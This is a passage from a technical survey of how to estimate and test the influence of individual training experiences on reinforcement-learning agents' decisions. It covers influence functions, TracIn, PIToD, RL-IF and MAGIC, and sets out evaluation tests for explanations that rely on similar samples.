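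The same arithmetic could explain an agent's decisions if the agent chose actions by comparing these neighbour averages. An ordinary deep Q-network computes its Q-values from shared weights instead, so the arithmetic doesn't carry over. Gottesman and colleagues also derived an exact formula for linear models, where the best-fitting weights have a closed-form solution. A deep network has no such solution, so an exact answer requires at least one new training run for each sample or group of samples the engineer wants to test.

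## Can the influence of a sample be estimated without retraining?

A replay buffer can hold a million transitions. If one training run takes a day, retraining without each transition in turn would take more than 2,700 years. Researchers therefore try to estimate influence from a single training run. Most methods use gradients, but one gives every experience its own part of the network, so the agent can later act without that part. None of the reinforcement-learning tests below uses an ordinary deep Q-network, and only some compare the estimates with the effect of removing samples.

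### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017) brought influence functions from classical statistics to machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Suppose the weights $\hat\theta$ minimise the average loss over $n$ training samples, where the loss $\ell(z,\theta)$ measures the error on sample $z$. Giving one sample slightly more or less weight moves this minimum, and the influence function is the rate at which it moves. To estimate the effect of removing the sample, one extrapolates from this rate to a weight of zero. The predicted change in an output $f$ is

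$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f(\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ measures how strongly the sample's loss depends on each weight. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Its inverse converts the gradient into a change in the weights, which is larger in directions where the loss is flat, and $\nabla f$ converts the weight change into a change in the output.

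In the earlier example, twenty transitions end the episode, ten with a reward of 10 and ten with a reward of 0, so the fitted value is 5. If the loss is half the squared error, $H$ is 1 and the gradient for a transition with a reward of 10 is 5 − 10 = −5. The formula predicts that removing one such transition changes the value by −5/20 = −0.25, and retraining without it gives a change of −0.26.

The influence-function formula assumes a fixed dataset, a fixed loss, a training run that reached a minimum, and an invertible Hessian. Deep networks often violate the last two assumptions, even in supervised learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* cites work by Bae and colleagues, who found that influence functions for such networks often approximate something other than leave-one-out retraining.

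Q-learning also violates the first two, because both the buffer and the targets keep changing during training. An engineer could freeze the final buffer and targets and apply the formula to them, but this would leave out influence through bootstrapping. Suppose an earlier state leads to the state above with no reward, so its value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Removing one success lowers the later state's value from 5 to 4.74 and the earlier state's from 4.5 to 4.26. With frozen targets, the earlier state's target stays at 4.5, so for a Q-table the formula predicts no change in that state's value.

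### Adding up the training steps

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, doesn't need a minimum or a Hessian. It goes through the training steps that used a sample and adds up how much each one changed the output. As *A Snapshot of Influence* presents it, the score is

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z_i) = \sum_{j:\,z_i\in\mathcal{B}_j} \eta_j\,\nabla f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_j,z_i)$$

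where $\mathcal{B}_j$ is the batch at step $j$ and $\eta_j$ the learning rate. If $f$ is a Q-value and the loss is half the squared temporal-difference error, this is the sum of one-step effects from the section on how samples change Q-values, with the sign reversed.

The individual terms remain valid when the target changes, because each can use the target that applied at its step. But the sum of these terms leaves out a step's effects on later updates, targets and data, and so does TracIn. *A Snapshot of Influence* warns that the errors from ignoring the effect on later data may compound exponentially over training rounds. The effect on later data is also hard to add to the formula, because the agent samples its experiences at random and one can't take a gradient through a random draw in the ordinary way.

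Like the one-step formula, TracIn assumes plain gradient descent, but many agents train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step using past gradients.

### A separate part of the network for each experience

In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate influence without using gradients. Their method, PIToD, has five steps.

1. The program gives each experience a random mask, a list of zeros and ones that switches off about half of the network.
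2. When it trains on the experience, it uses and updates only the part that the mask leaves on. The training target also comes from the masked network.
3. To "remove" the experience, it flips the mask. The agent now runs only on the part that never trained directly on that experience.
4. It measures the agent's performance with the flipped mask. This can be the return, the error of the Q-values, or another quantity.
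5. It subtracts the performance of the full network. To make the difference more pronounced, it can subtract the performance with the original mask instead.

In practice, switching single weights on and off made the agents learn poorly. Hiraoka and colleagues therefore built each network from 20 small networks, and the mask switches each of these on or off as a whole.

Suppose the simulated car has four small networks and averages their Q-values. Only networks 1 and 2 are trained on the crash at the wet junction, and their Q-values are higher for braking than for coasting, by 1.2 and 0.8. In networks 3 and 4, the Q-values are higher for coasting, by 0.1 and 0.3. The average over all four favours braking by 0.4, so the car brakes. The flipped mask keeps only networks 3 and 4, whose average favours coasting by 0.2, so the car coasts. The comparison takes two passes through the network and no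 retraining.

The removal isn't complete, though. Suppose another transition trains networks 2 and 3. Its temporal-difference error depends on the combined output of both, and its target comes from older copies of both. Network 2 learned from the crash, so some of the crash's effect reaches network 3. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that the flipped part is free of the experience's influence, but they assume that each experience dominates the part of the network it trains and that other experiences have a negligible effect there. That assumption is hard to believe when so many experiences share 20 small networks.

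Flipping one group's mask also weakens the effect of other groups of experiences. Two random masks agree in half of their positions on average, but some pairs agree in many more. In the longest experiments, the buffer contained 300 groups, each with its own mask. If the program draws these masks independently, we should expect one or two of the other groups to agree with any given mask in at least 16 of the 20 positions. Flipping that mask also removes most of those groups' direct effect, so we can't tell from the estimate which group was responsible.

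### How accurate the masks are

Hiraoka and colleagues found that a single experience had a negligible effect on performance, so they gave each block of 5,000 consecutive experiences a shared mask. All the results below concern such blocks, so they don't show whether PIToD can estimate the influence of the few experiences in a typical similar-sample explanation.

The agents were soft actor-critics, not deep Q-networks. An actor-critic has two networks: the critic estimates Q-values, and the actor learns to choose actions with high estimates. The agents controlled four simulated robots: Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid.

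Hiraoka and colleagues tested the method by measuring each experience's effect on its own training loss. In policy evaluation, where the critic learns, the temporal-difference error on an experience should be larger with the flipped mask than with the original one, because only the part of the network kept by the original mask was trained on that experience. This held for more than 90% of experiences in all four tasks, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In policy improvement, where the actor learns, the critic's value for the actor's choice should be lower with the flipped mask. This held for more than 70% of experiences in Hopper, 80% in Walker2d and Ant, and 90% in Humanoid.

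This is a weaker test than removing experiences and retraining. Networks usually fit data they trained on better than data they didn't, so an estimate can have the right sign and still be far too large or too small. In the policy evaluation check, the target also comes from the part with the original mask, which gives that part a further advantage. An experience's effect on its own loss also doesn't show how it affects a decision elsewhere. The paper reports no comparison with retraining after removal.

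For Humanoid, PIToD took about $1.4\times10^5$ seconds, or 1.6 days (the paper rounds this to one day), while leave-one-out retraining would take an estimated 462 days. Hiraoka and colleagues calculated the estimate from the average time per training step. It corresponds to about 300 full training runs, one for each block of experiences.

PIToD changes the network's architecture and training, so it can't explain an agent already trained without it. Hiraoka and colleagues acknowledge that switching off half of the network often makes learning worse, and that the method may not suit questions about the original agent. In principle, an engineer could build a deep Q-network with PIToD and measure the action gap instead of the return to see how a block of experiences affects one decision.

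### Repairing agents with flipped masks

Hiraoka and colleagues also used the masks to repair agents. They trained ten agents per task and chose the two with the worst results. At regular intervals, they tried the flipped mask of every block and kept the one that improved performance most. In Hopper, the two agents' average return rose from about 1,000 to more than 3,000. In Humanoid, the error of the Q-values relative to the agent's actual returns fell from about 30 to about 20 late in training. Some of the harmful experiences in Hopper showed the robot stumbling or falling.

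These results show that the procedure can find a better agent inside a bad one, but not that the removed experiences made the agent bad, because each flipped mask also selects a different half of the network. The best of several hundred halves might outperform the full network even if someone had assigned the masks to experiences after training. Random masks that belong to no experience would have been a good control, but the paper reports none. The search for the best return also took up to three million additional interactions with the simulator.

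In another experiment, the agent received 5,000 harmful experiences halfway through training on eight other control tasks. Their rewards had the wrong sign and were 100 times too large. PIToD estimated that these experiences strongly influenced their own temporal-difference error in every task except humanoid-run. That is encouraging, although such extreme rewards would probably also stand out in a simple list of large temporal-difference errors. PIToD also estimated that the planted experiences made the Q-values more accurate and that some other experiences made them less accurate. Hiraoka and colleagues suspect that the planted data made it harder to learn from the rest.

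### Influence within one training round

PPO makes the problem of changing data easier to contain. It alternates between collecting a buffer of experiences with the current policy and training on that buffer for several steps, then discards the buffer and starts again. *A Snapshot of Influence* therefore measures influence only within a round, where the data are fixed. The score of record $z_i$ in round $k$ is

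$$I_i = \sum_{j:\,z_i\in\mathcal{B}^{(k)}_j} \nabla f(\theta^{(k)}_j)\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}(\theta^{(k)}_j,z_i)$$

where $\mathcal{L}^{\text{PPO}}$ is the objective that PPO tries to increase. A positive score means that training on the record pushed $f$ up. To explain a decision, $f$ is the logarithm of the probability of the chosen action in the query state. To find records that help or harm learning in general, $f$ is a stand-in for the expected return.

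One experiment tracked the records with the highest scores for a simulated driving agent's decision to slow down behind another vehicle, as the agent learned to do this. Early in training, these records came from all kinds of traffic, and in most of them slowing down had turned out better than expected or another action had turned out worse than expected. Later, they came mainly from situations that resembled the query, with a vehicle close ahead. Near the end of training, most scores were close to zero and showed no clear pattern.

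The paper measures this change with a quantity called roughness:

$$\text{roughness} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,(\tilde I_i-\tilde I_j)^2}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the similarity of two records and $\tilde I_i$ is a rescaled influence score. For two very similar records, scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give a squared difference of 0.01, while scores of 0.9 and −0.5 give 1.96. Roughness was high early in training and then fell sharply, so similarity predicted influence poorly at first and much better later. A list of similar situations would therefore miss much of what first taught an agent like this one to slow down.

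This evidence covers only one behaviour and depends on the influence scores being correct. Gradient scores also tend to be similar for records that the network represents similarly, so the scoring method may explain part of the later agreement.

In another experiment, the researchers removed the records with negative scores for the return and retrained from the start of the same round. The retrained agents consistently achieved higher returns than the originals. This experiment measured the effect of actually removing records, but it removed many at once, so it doesn't test the scores of individual records. When the researchers applied the filter in every round, the agents matched the performance of standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds, while filtering at random did worse than standard training. Removing every record with a negative score was often not the best choice. The paper suggests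 that this is because the influences of separate records don't add up, and it acknowledges that the scores lack a clear interpretation in terms of what would have happened without a record.

### Influence over later rounds

In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found samples that appeared harmful within their own round but improved the agent over several rounds. They also found that scores from a single round tend to overrate samples from late in an episode.

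Their method, RL-IF, follows the effect of leaving out one use of a sample through later training. Let $\Delta_0$ be the resulting displacement of the weights at the start of a later round. Each training step $j$ of that round changes the displacement by

$$\Delta_j = (I-\eta H_j)\,\Delta_{j-1} + B_j\,\Delta_0$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The first term is the optimisation effect. $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch, and the term describes how training on that batch shrinks or enlarges the displacement. The second term is the sampling effect. A displaced policy collects different data, and $B_j$ estimates how that changes the training step.

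Suppose a network has only one weight. If leaving out a sample shifts that weight by 0.1, and every later step removes a tenth of the remaining shift, then $0.1\times0.9^{10}\approx0.035$ remains after ten steps. TracIn would still use the full 0.1. RL-IF multiplies the final shift by the gradient of $f$ to estimate the change in the output. It can score all the samples in a single backward pass through the recorded training steps, because the later steps act on every shift in the same way.

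Liu and colleagues compared these estimates with the effects of actually removing data. For two simulated robots, they chose 100 random groups of 4,096 records, removed each group, and retrained the agent 32 times per group over two rounds. In the second round, the retrained agents collected their own data. For single samples, they used FrozenLake. The table shows how well each method's estimates correlated with the measured effects. The first two columns are rank correlations and the last is a Pearson correlation.

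| | Ant, groups | HalfCheetah, groups | FrozenLake, single samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| RL-IF, optimisation effect only | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| RL-IF, both effects | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

RL-IF beats TracIn on both robots, but correlations of about 0.2 are weak. An engineer who used these scores to pick the most influential group would often be wrong. Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the retrained agents, which limits how well any estimate can do.

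The sampling effect made no visible difference for the robots but seemed to help in FrozenLake. Liu and colleagues point out that the FrozenLake agent had a learning rate 50 times higher and a much flatter loss. The two lower FrozenLake scores have large standard errors, about 0.16, so they can't be ranked reliably.

They then used the optimisation-only version to filter training data. Across six tasks, agents trained on the filtered data needed on average 42.8% fewer rounds of data collection to match standard training. This shows that the scores are informative about groups of records, but not that any particular score is accurate. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent and PPO-style training, without a long-lived replay buffer.

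### When logged data can't give the answer

All the methods so far approximate the effect of a sample. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* addresses the more basic question of whether recorded data contain enough information to calculate this effect at all.

The paper separates two effects of leaving out one use of one experience. The fixed-log effect corresponds to replaying the training log without that use. The full effect corresponds to rerunning the interaction from that point, so later data can change too.

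The main negative result is that fixed-log information can't determine the full effect in general. The proof constructs two-round environments that have the same probability for every possible log and the same fixed-log effect for each log, but different full effects.

For example, suppose one of two supervisors chooses the car's next test road after inspecting its network weights. The first gives every car a 50% chance of a wet road. The second also gives the original car a 50% chance, but would send a less cautious car onto wet roads more often. Without the crash, the car would have been less cautious, so only the second supervisor would have sent it onto more wet roads. The original car's logs look the same under both supervisors, so the engineer can't tell from them which one chose the roads.

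The paper also proves a positive result. The full effect can be calculated from logged data under these conditions:

- The agent affects later data only through its actions. Given the history of states, actions and rewards, its weights must not affect the next state or reward in any other way.
- The engineer knows the agent's training rule and the probability with which it chooses each action.
- The original agent had some chance of producing every sequence of events that the altered agent could produce.
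- The engineer can calculate the quantity of interest for the altered agent from the same data. A Q-value for a fixed query qualifies, because it depends only on the network's weights.

A driving simulator normally satisfies the first condition, since the road doesn't respond to the car's weights. The calculation then gives each logged continuation a weight equal to

$$\Lambda = \prod_{s=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi'_s(a_s\mid x_s)}{\pi_s(a_s\mid x_s)}$$

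where $\pi_s$ and $\pi'_s$ are the original and altered agents' probabilities of taking the recorded action $a_s$ in situation $x_s$. Continuations that the altered agent would have made more likely count for more.

This is still far from a practical method for deep Q-networks. Suppose the car has three actions and explores at random 10% of the time. It takes its preferred action with probability 0.933 and each of the others with probability 0.033. If the altered car prefers a different action in one situation, a log that contains this action gets 28 times the weight. After three such disagreements, the factor is about 22,000, so a few rare logs can determine the whole estimate. The result also requires knowing the full distribution of logs that follow the experience, but one training run provides only one log. The engineer must still run the altered training on every log, so the result avoids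 collecting new data but not retraining. For agents with a replay buffer, according to the paper, the framework would have to be extended to include the buffer's contents and the random draws from it.

The paper proves that in some two-round tasks with two actions, the expected fixed-log effect is negative while the full effect is positive. It also proves that the difference between the two effects in this kind of task shrinks with the square of the learning rate, if the learning rate is small and the probability of each action stays away from 0 and 1. This gives some support for using methods that ignore later data when training takes small steps, although the proof is for a much simpler learner than a deep Q-network.

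### Exact gradients through training

RL-IF approximates how a small change affects the rest of training. If all random choices are fixed, a program can calculate this exactly, because training is then a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations. *MAGIC* (Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, 2025) introduced a method of this kind for supervised learning. It works backwards through the whole training run to compute the exact derivative of one output with respect to the weights of all training samples at once. The program doesn't need to store every intermediate version of the network, because it can recompute them from saved checkpoints.

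There seems to be no published application of MAGIC to Q-learning. The overview of related methods in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* lists none that differentiates through the training of a deep Q-network. The calculation itself is possible for a fixed sequence of batches. If $\Delta$ is the displacement of the network's weights and $\Delta^-$ that of the target network's, one plain gradient step on a transition changes the displacement to

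$$\Delta_{\text{new}} = \big[I+\alpha(\delta\,\nabla^2Q-\nabla Q\,\nabla Q^\top)\big]\Delta + \alpha\gamma\,\nabla Q\,(\nabla Q')^\top\Delta^-$$

where $Q'$ is the target network's value for the best next action. The last term is the route through bootstrapping, which TracIn leaves out.

In the earlier corridor example, the agent gets its reward two steps after the start. Suppose each update now closes half the gap to its target, and a weight $w$, normally 1, scales the updates from the rewarded transition. If the program draws the rewarded, middle and start transitions once each, in that order, their values become $0.5w$, $0.225w$ and about $0.101w$. The start value's derivative with respect to $w$ is about 0.101, and removing the reward lowers the value by the same amount. TracIn, however, gives the rewarded transition no influence here.

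But an exact derivative doesn't guarantee a correct estimate of removal. If the program draws the rewarded transition ten times, the value of the last state is

$$1-(1-0.5w)^{10}$$

At $w=1$ this is 0.999, and its derivative is about 0.01. Extrapolating to $w=0$ predicts that removing the transition would lower the value by 0.01, but the actual drop would be 0.999. Each of the ten draws matters little because the agent would have learned almost the same value from the other nine. Methods that score one use at a time have the same problem when their scores are added up.

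Q-learning also makes it harder for an influence estimate to include a sample's effect on later data. In PPO, the action probabilities change smoothly with the weights, so their derivative shows how the data will shift. In a deep Q-network, a small change in the weights either leaves the preferred action the same or switches it completely. The derivative of its action choice is zero except at the switch, so it misses the change in behaviour and in the data that follow.

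A fair test of any of these methods on a deep Q-network would compare the method's estimates with the results of repeated retraining. Alternatively, the test could start with a table-based agent like that of Irfan and colleagues, where a sample's influence can be calculated exactly from the log.

| Method | Quantity estimated | Learner tested | Check against real removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | Effect of changing a sample's weight at the minimum of a fixed loss | Supervised models | Yes, with mixed results for deep networks |
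| TracIn | Sum of the direct effects of the steps that used a sample | Supervised networks, PPO | In PPO, correlations of 0.06 and 0.14 for groups and 0.54 for single samples |
| PIToD | Change in performance when the agent uses only the part that didn't train on a block of 5,000 experiences | Soft actor-critic | None, only a check of the sign of each experience's effect on its own loss |
| Scores within one PPO round | Direct effect of a record during that round | PPO | Removing records with negative scores together raised returns |
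| RL-IF | Approximate effect of one use of a sample over several rounds | PPO | Correlations of 0.19 and 0.22 for groups and 0.69 for single samples |
| Reweighted logs | Effect of one use of an experience, including changes in later data | Mathematical models only | None |
| MAGIC | Exact derivative of an output with respect to each sample's weight | Supervised networks | Yes in supervised learning, apparently none in Q-learning |

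## How can an explanation by similar samples be tested?

An engineer can test an explanation by similar samples by deciding exactly what it claims and then looking for evidence that could prove the claim wrong. There are plenty of tests to choose from. For *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations and sorted the measures they found into 41 groups. But each test suits only some claims:

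| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The samples look like sensible precedents | Check whether they share the query's action or subgoal | Whether the network uses what they have in common |
| The search depends on what the network learned | Repeat the search with random weights or shuffled rewards | Whether it reflects the parts of the network that matter |
| The network acts alike wherever the explanation applies | Measure consistency and sufficiency | How the network came to act that way |
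| The samples caused the decision | Retrain without them and compare with matched removals | Whether the result holds for other queries and kinds of training |

### Three tests on classifiers

In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) compared 14 ways of picking the most relevant training sample. They used classifiers for images, text and tables of data, and repeated each of three tests ten times with 500 queries.

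- The model randomisation test ranks all training samples by their relevance to a query, once with the trained network and once with a randomly initialised one. The correlation between the two rankings should be close to zero.
- The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked sample belongs to the class the network predicts for the query. "This is a cat because a similar picture was a dog" fails.
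- The identical subclass test merges the classes at random into two groups and trains a network to tell the groups apart. The top-ranked sample should still share the query's original class. If cats and frogs are both in group A, a frog is a poor precedent for a cat.

They treat the model randomisation test as a minimal requirement for faithfulness, and the identical class and identical subclass tests as minimal requirements for plausibility. The table shows half of the measures, with their average success rates on the two plausibility tests.

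| Measure | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw input | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product of loss gradients | Passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |
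| Influence functions | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |

Distance between raw inputs fails the model randomisation test by construction, because it never uses the network.

The last hidden layer was much better than raw inputs at finding samples of the same class, but no better at finding samples of the same subclass. This is probably because the network only had to tell the two classes apart, so separating cats from frogs in its last layer would have helped little. A deep Q-network might likewise represent different situations similarly if they call for the same action.

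Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of loss gradients, which did best on both plausibility tests. However, part of its near-perfect score on the identical class test follows from how the measure is defined. The loss gradient depends on a sample's label, and for the query they used the network's predicted label. They show that in a linear classifier the measure equals the cosine of the two inputs multiplied by the cosine of the two prediction errors. With only two classes, the cosine of the errors is 1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. As long as the inputs point in roughly the same direction, the top-ranked sample must share the query's label.

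This advantage doesn't carry over to a deep Q-network. When the car is about to act, the reward and next state aren't known yet, so the query has no training target and no loss gradient. The gradient kernel from the earlier sections uses the gradient of the Q-value instead. We therefore can't infer from the score of 0.996 how well gradient similarity would do on Q-values.

### Why influence functions score low

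Influence functions have the lowest scores in the table, although they are designed to estimate the effect of removing a sample. One possible reason is that a sample can influence a decision without being a good precedent for it. For example, the crash at the wet junction taught the car to brake, but the car accelerated in that crash. In the driving experiment of Irfan and colleagues, most of the groups of experiences that explained a decision consisted of earlier attempts at the rejected action. A test that required the recorded action to match the query's would reject all of these groups, even though replaying the log had confirmed their effect.

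Hanawa and colleagues found another reason, which is that influence functions and the plain dot product both give high scores to samples with long gradients. Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A sample whose gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query's gradient gets a dot product of 0.9. A sample whose gradient has length 20 and a cosine of only 0.1 gets 2, so it ranks higher. Few training samples had such long gradients, but influence functions selected almost only those, whatever the query was.

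The same could easily happen with a deep Q-network. The loss gradient of a transition is proportional to its temporal-difference error, so a collision with an error of −102 has a gradient about 100 times as long as a similar transition with an error of −1. The collision might therefore rank first for every query. That ranking could be correct, because one collision can affect many decisions, or it could be an artefact of the formula. Only removing the collision and retraining the network would show which explanation is right.

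A low score on the identical class test shows that a measure is a poor way to choose precedents. But neither a low score nor a high one shows whether the measure's estimates of causal influence are correct.

### The same tests on a deep Q-network

Hanawa and colleagues tested only classifiers. The versions below are an adaptation to deep Q-networks, not established tests.

- Same greedy action: the engineer runs the finished network on the state of the nearest sample and checks whether it prefers the same action as in the query. The recorded action won't do, because the finished network may no longer prefer it.
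- Same subgoal: a person or a program labels states by what the agent needs to do, such as stopping for a red light or slowing for a bend. The nearest sample should have the same label as the query.
- Reinitialised network: the engineer repeats the search with random weights and compares the results.
- Shuffled rewards: the engineer keeps the transitions fixed, reassigns their rewards at random, and trains a second network from the same starting weights. If the search returns the same samples for both networks, they don't reflect what the original network learned from rewards.

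The greedy-action test needs a baseline. Suppose the car coasts in 80% of states, brakes in 15% and accelerates in 5%. A sample drawn at random then matches the query's action $0.8^2+0.15^2+0.05^2 = 66.5\%$ of the time. A search that scores 70% is barely better than chance overall, and it could still fail on most braking queries. Reporting the score separately for each action is therefore better.

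The subgoal test corresponds to the identical subclass test. It can detect when a search explains braking at a bend with a sample of braking at a red light, merely because the action is the same. But a faithful search could also return that sample if the network itself doesn't distinguish red lights from bends. Hanawa and colleagues first confirmed that their classifiers had learned the subclasses, and a deep Q-network would need a similar check.

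Akhavan Rahnama (2023) calls this difficulty the blame problem in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*. When an explanation does badly in a test, it is often unclear whether the explanation or the model is to blame. He discusses explanations that score input features, but the problem is the same for retrieved samples. If a search returns patches of shadow as precedents for coasting towards the fallen motorcyclist, this absurd-looking explanation may accurately reflect a serious fault in the car. An engineer who "fixed" the search to return motorcyclists would then hide the fault.

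Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test explanation methods on simple models whose workings are known, although he sees limits to this too. A suitable model for testing retrieved samples might be neural episodic control, where the stored samples used to compute each Q-value are known exactly, or a table-based agent whose training log an engineer can replay.

Both randomisation tests also depend on how the engineer compares the results. Hanawa and colleagues correlated the rankings of all training samples, but a viewer sees only the top five. Two rankings of a million transitions could agree well overall because both place night driving far from a daytime query, yet share none of their top five. It therefore makes sense to report the overlap between the two short lists as well. Two random lists of five from a million would almost never share a sample, so even one shared sample suggests that the search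 results don't depend entirely on what the network learned.

### Why randomisation tests can't rank methods

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue that a lower correlation after randomisation does not necessarily mean a method is more faithful. They studied heat-maps of important pixels, and compared randomisation tests with a test that blurs the supposedly important parts of an image and measures how much the prediction changes. Some methods that did poorly in the randomisation tests clearly beat several gradient-based methods in the blurring test.

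Two explanations have been given for why a randomisation test can mislead. Pure noise does very well in the test because two noisy maps have almost nothing in common. Also, randomising the upper layers of a network leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do, and a faithful map should show it as irrelevant both before and after randomisation.

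Both points seem to apply to retrieved samples too, although Binder and colleagues didn't test such samples. Suppose a program uses the network's weights as the seed for a random number generator and returns five random transitions. Any change to the weights gives a completely different list, so the program passes the test, but its explanations are worthless. An untrained network often produces similar activations for similar screens. Some situations that look alike also call for the same treatment, so a good search may return some of the same samples for a trained and an untrained network.

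The test also depends on which layers the engineer randomises. If only the output weights change, the activations of the last hidden layer stay the same, and so does every list based on them, even though the car now drives differently. Such a search is limited because it ignores the output weights, which determine how the activations affect the action gap.

A randomisation test can reject a search that ignores the network, but if two searches pass, it can't show which is more faithful.

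### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) measure faithfulness by comparing a model's predictions on inputs that fit the same explanation. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, they define two measures for a query $x$ with prediction $f(x)$ and explanation $e(x)$:

$$\text{consistency}(x) = \Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x')=e(x)\big)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(x) = \Pr\big(f(x')=f(x)\;\big|\;e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\big)$$

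Here $x'$ is another input of the kind the model receives in use. Consistency covers inputs that receive the same explanation. Sufficiency covers every input to which the explanation applies, even those that would receive a different one. For example, if a model labels a photograph "savannah" because it contains a zebra, sufficiency means that the model should give the same label to any other photograph with a zebra, including one whose label would be explained by a baobab tree.

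Dasgupta and colleagues consider nearest-neighbour explanations, in which a program returns the closest sample from a fixed set of prototypes. Suppose 100 states from test drives all have the same closest prototype, a stop at a junction. The network brakes in 90 states and coasts in 10. The consistency of the explanation is 0.9 for a braking query and 0.1 for a coasting query, and the average over all 100 states is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.1 = 0.82$.

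Sufficiency requires a rule for when a prototype applies to a state. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest two:

- The prototype applies if it is the state's nearest neighbour. Sufficiency is then the same as consistency, and a person can't check whether the prototype applies without seeing the whole set.
- The prototype applies if it lies within a fixed distance of the state. This is easier to check. If 400 test states lie within that distance of the stored stop and the network brakes in 240 of them, the sufficiency for a braking query is 0.6.

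The action-gap bound for the last hidden layer can be applied to the distance rule. In the example from the section on closeness, braking has a Q-value 0.3 higher than coasting at the prototype, and coasting is the only close alternative. The bound then guarantees that the network brakes within a distance of 0.15, so sufficiency is exactly 1 for any distance below that. The engineer has to measure sufficiency for larger distances.

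Consistency is a poor test of explanations found by an ordinary search of a replay buffer. With a million candidates, hardly any two test states share the same nearest sample, and almost none share the same list of five. A test state that shares its explanation with no other trivially has a consistency of 1. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that nobody can verify a system's faithfulness unless its explanations group inputs together. The distance rule avoids this problem because many states can lie near one sample.

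Both measures also depend on where the car drives. The same stored stop may be sufficient on open roads, where braking nearly always follows, but not at junctions. An engineer should measure sufficiency again before using the explanations in a new city.

High sufficiency shows that the network usually takes the same action in states near the sample, which supports the claim that the network treats them alike. Sufficiency also needs a baseline, because an agent that always coasts gets a perfect score with any explanation. It can't show what caused the behaviour, because the engineer calculates it from the finished network, and that same network would get the same score even if it had never trained on the displayed sample.

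### Removing the neighbours and matched controls

To test whether the displayed samples caused the decision, the engineer has to remove them and retrain the network. Removing almost any data changes a network a little, so the engineer also has to check whether removing these samples changes the decision more than removing others does.

1. Fix the query and the number of neighbours in advance, and choose whether to retrain on a fixed dataset, replay the training log or let the agent collect new data.
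2. Retrieve the neighbours with the finished network.
3. For each neighbour, pick a control sample with the same recorded action and about the same age that isn't close to the query.
4. Train several agents without the neighbours and several without the controls, with the same random seeds in both groups. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights.
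5. For each agent, record the action gap at the query and the action it prefers there.
6. Compare the average changes in the gap, and compare how often the action changes.

Matching by action matters because removing any five braking samples may lower the value of braking a little. Matching by age matters because the network has had less time to train on recent transitions, so old neighbours might seem more influential than recent controls only because it had trained on them more often. It is also best to pick different controls for each seed, so that one unusual control sample can't decide the result. For comparison, Irfan and colleagues removed the same number of other hazards at random, without matching by action or age.

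The engineer could also match the size of the temporal-difference error, to test whether similarity adds any information beyond a list of large errors.

The action gap should always be the original action's Q-value minus that of the original alternative, so that it turns negative if the preference reverses. The average gap alone can also miss an important effect. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) shows that training samples can drastically change how much a result varies between training runs without necessarily changing its average. Suppose the average gap between braking and coasting is 0.5 with or without the neighbours, but removing them raises the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.5. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, practically every car brakes with the neighbours, but about one in six coasts without them.

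Literature searches have found no study that compares a deep Q-network's nearest neighbours in the replay buffer with the measured influence of the same samples. The sign check by Hiraoka and colleagues doesn't make this comparison, because it only covered each sample's effect on its own loss.

The closest evidence comes from small image classifiers. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) trained networks with and without individual training images and measured the change in loss on test images. They compared these changes with several estimates, including the cosine similarity of loss gradients, which did very well in Hanawa and colleagues' tests. On average over many training runs, none of the estimates correlated with the measured effects.

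This is a reason not to treat a plausible precedent as a cause, but it is weak evidence against gradient similarity specifically, because the measured effects were mostly noise. Even with training sets of only 150 or 500 images, the average p-value for the effect of removing an image was 0.331 for handwritten digits and 0.692 for colour photographs when each run started from different weights. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would give an average of about 0.5. Stable effects were rare, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend trusting estimates of influence only for the pairs of training and test images that show them.

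The gradient cosine's p-values were much lower than those of the measured effects (0.003 against 0.356), so its scores varied less between runs than the effects they were supposed to estimate. Nguyen and colleagues call this overconfident. Similarly, a search that returns the same five neighbours for every trained copy of the car may seem reliable even if their influence differs completely from copy to copy.

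### How many training runs the comparison needs

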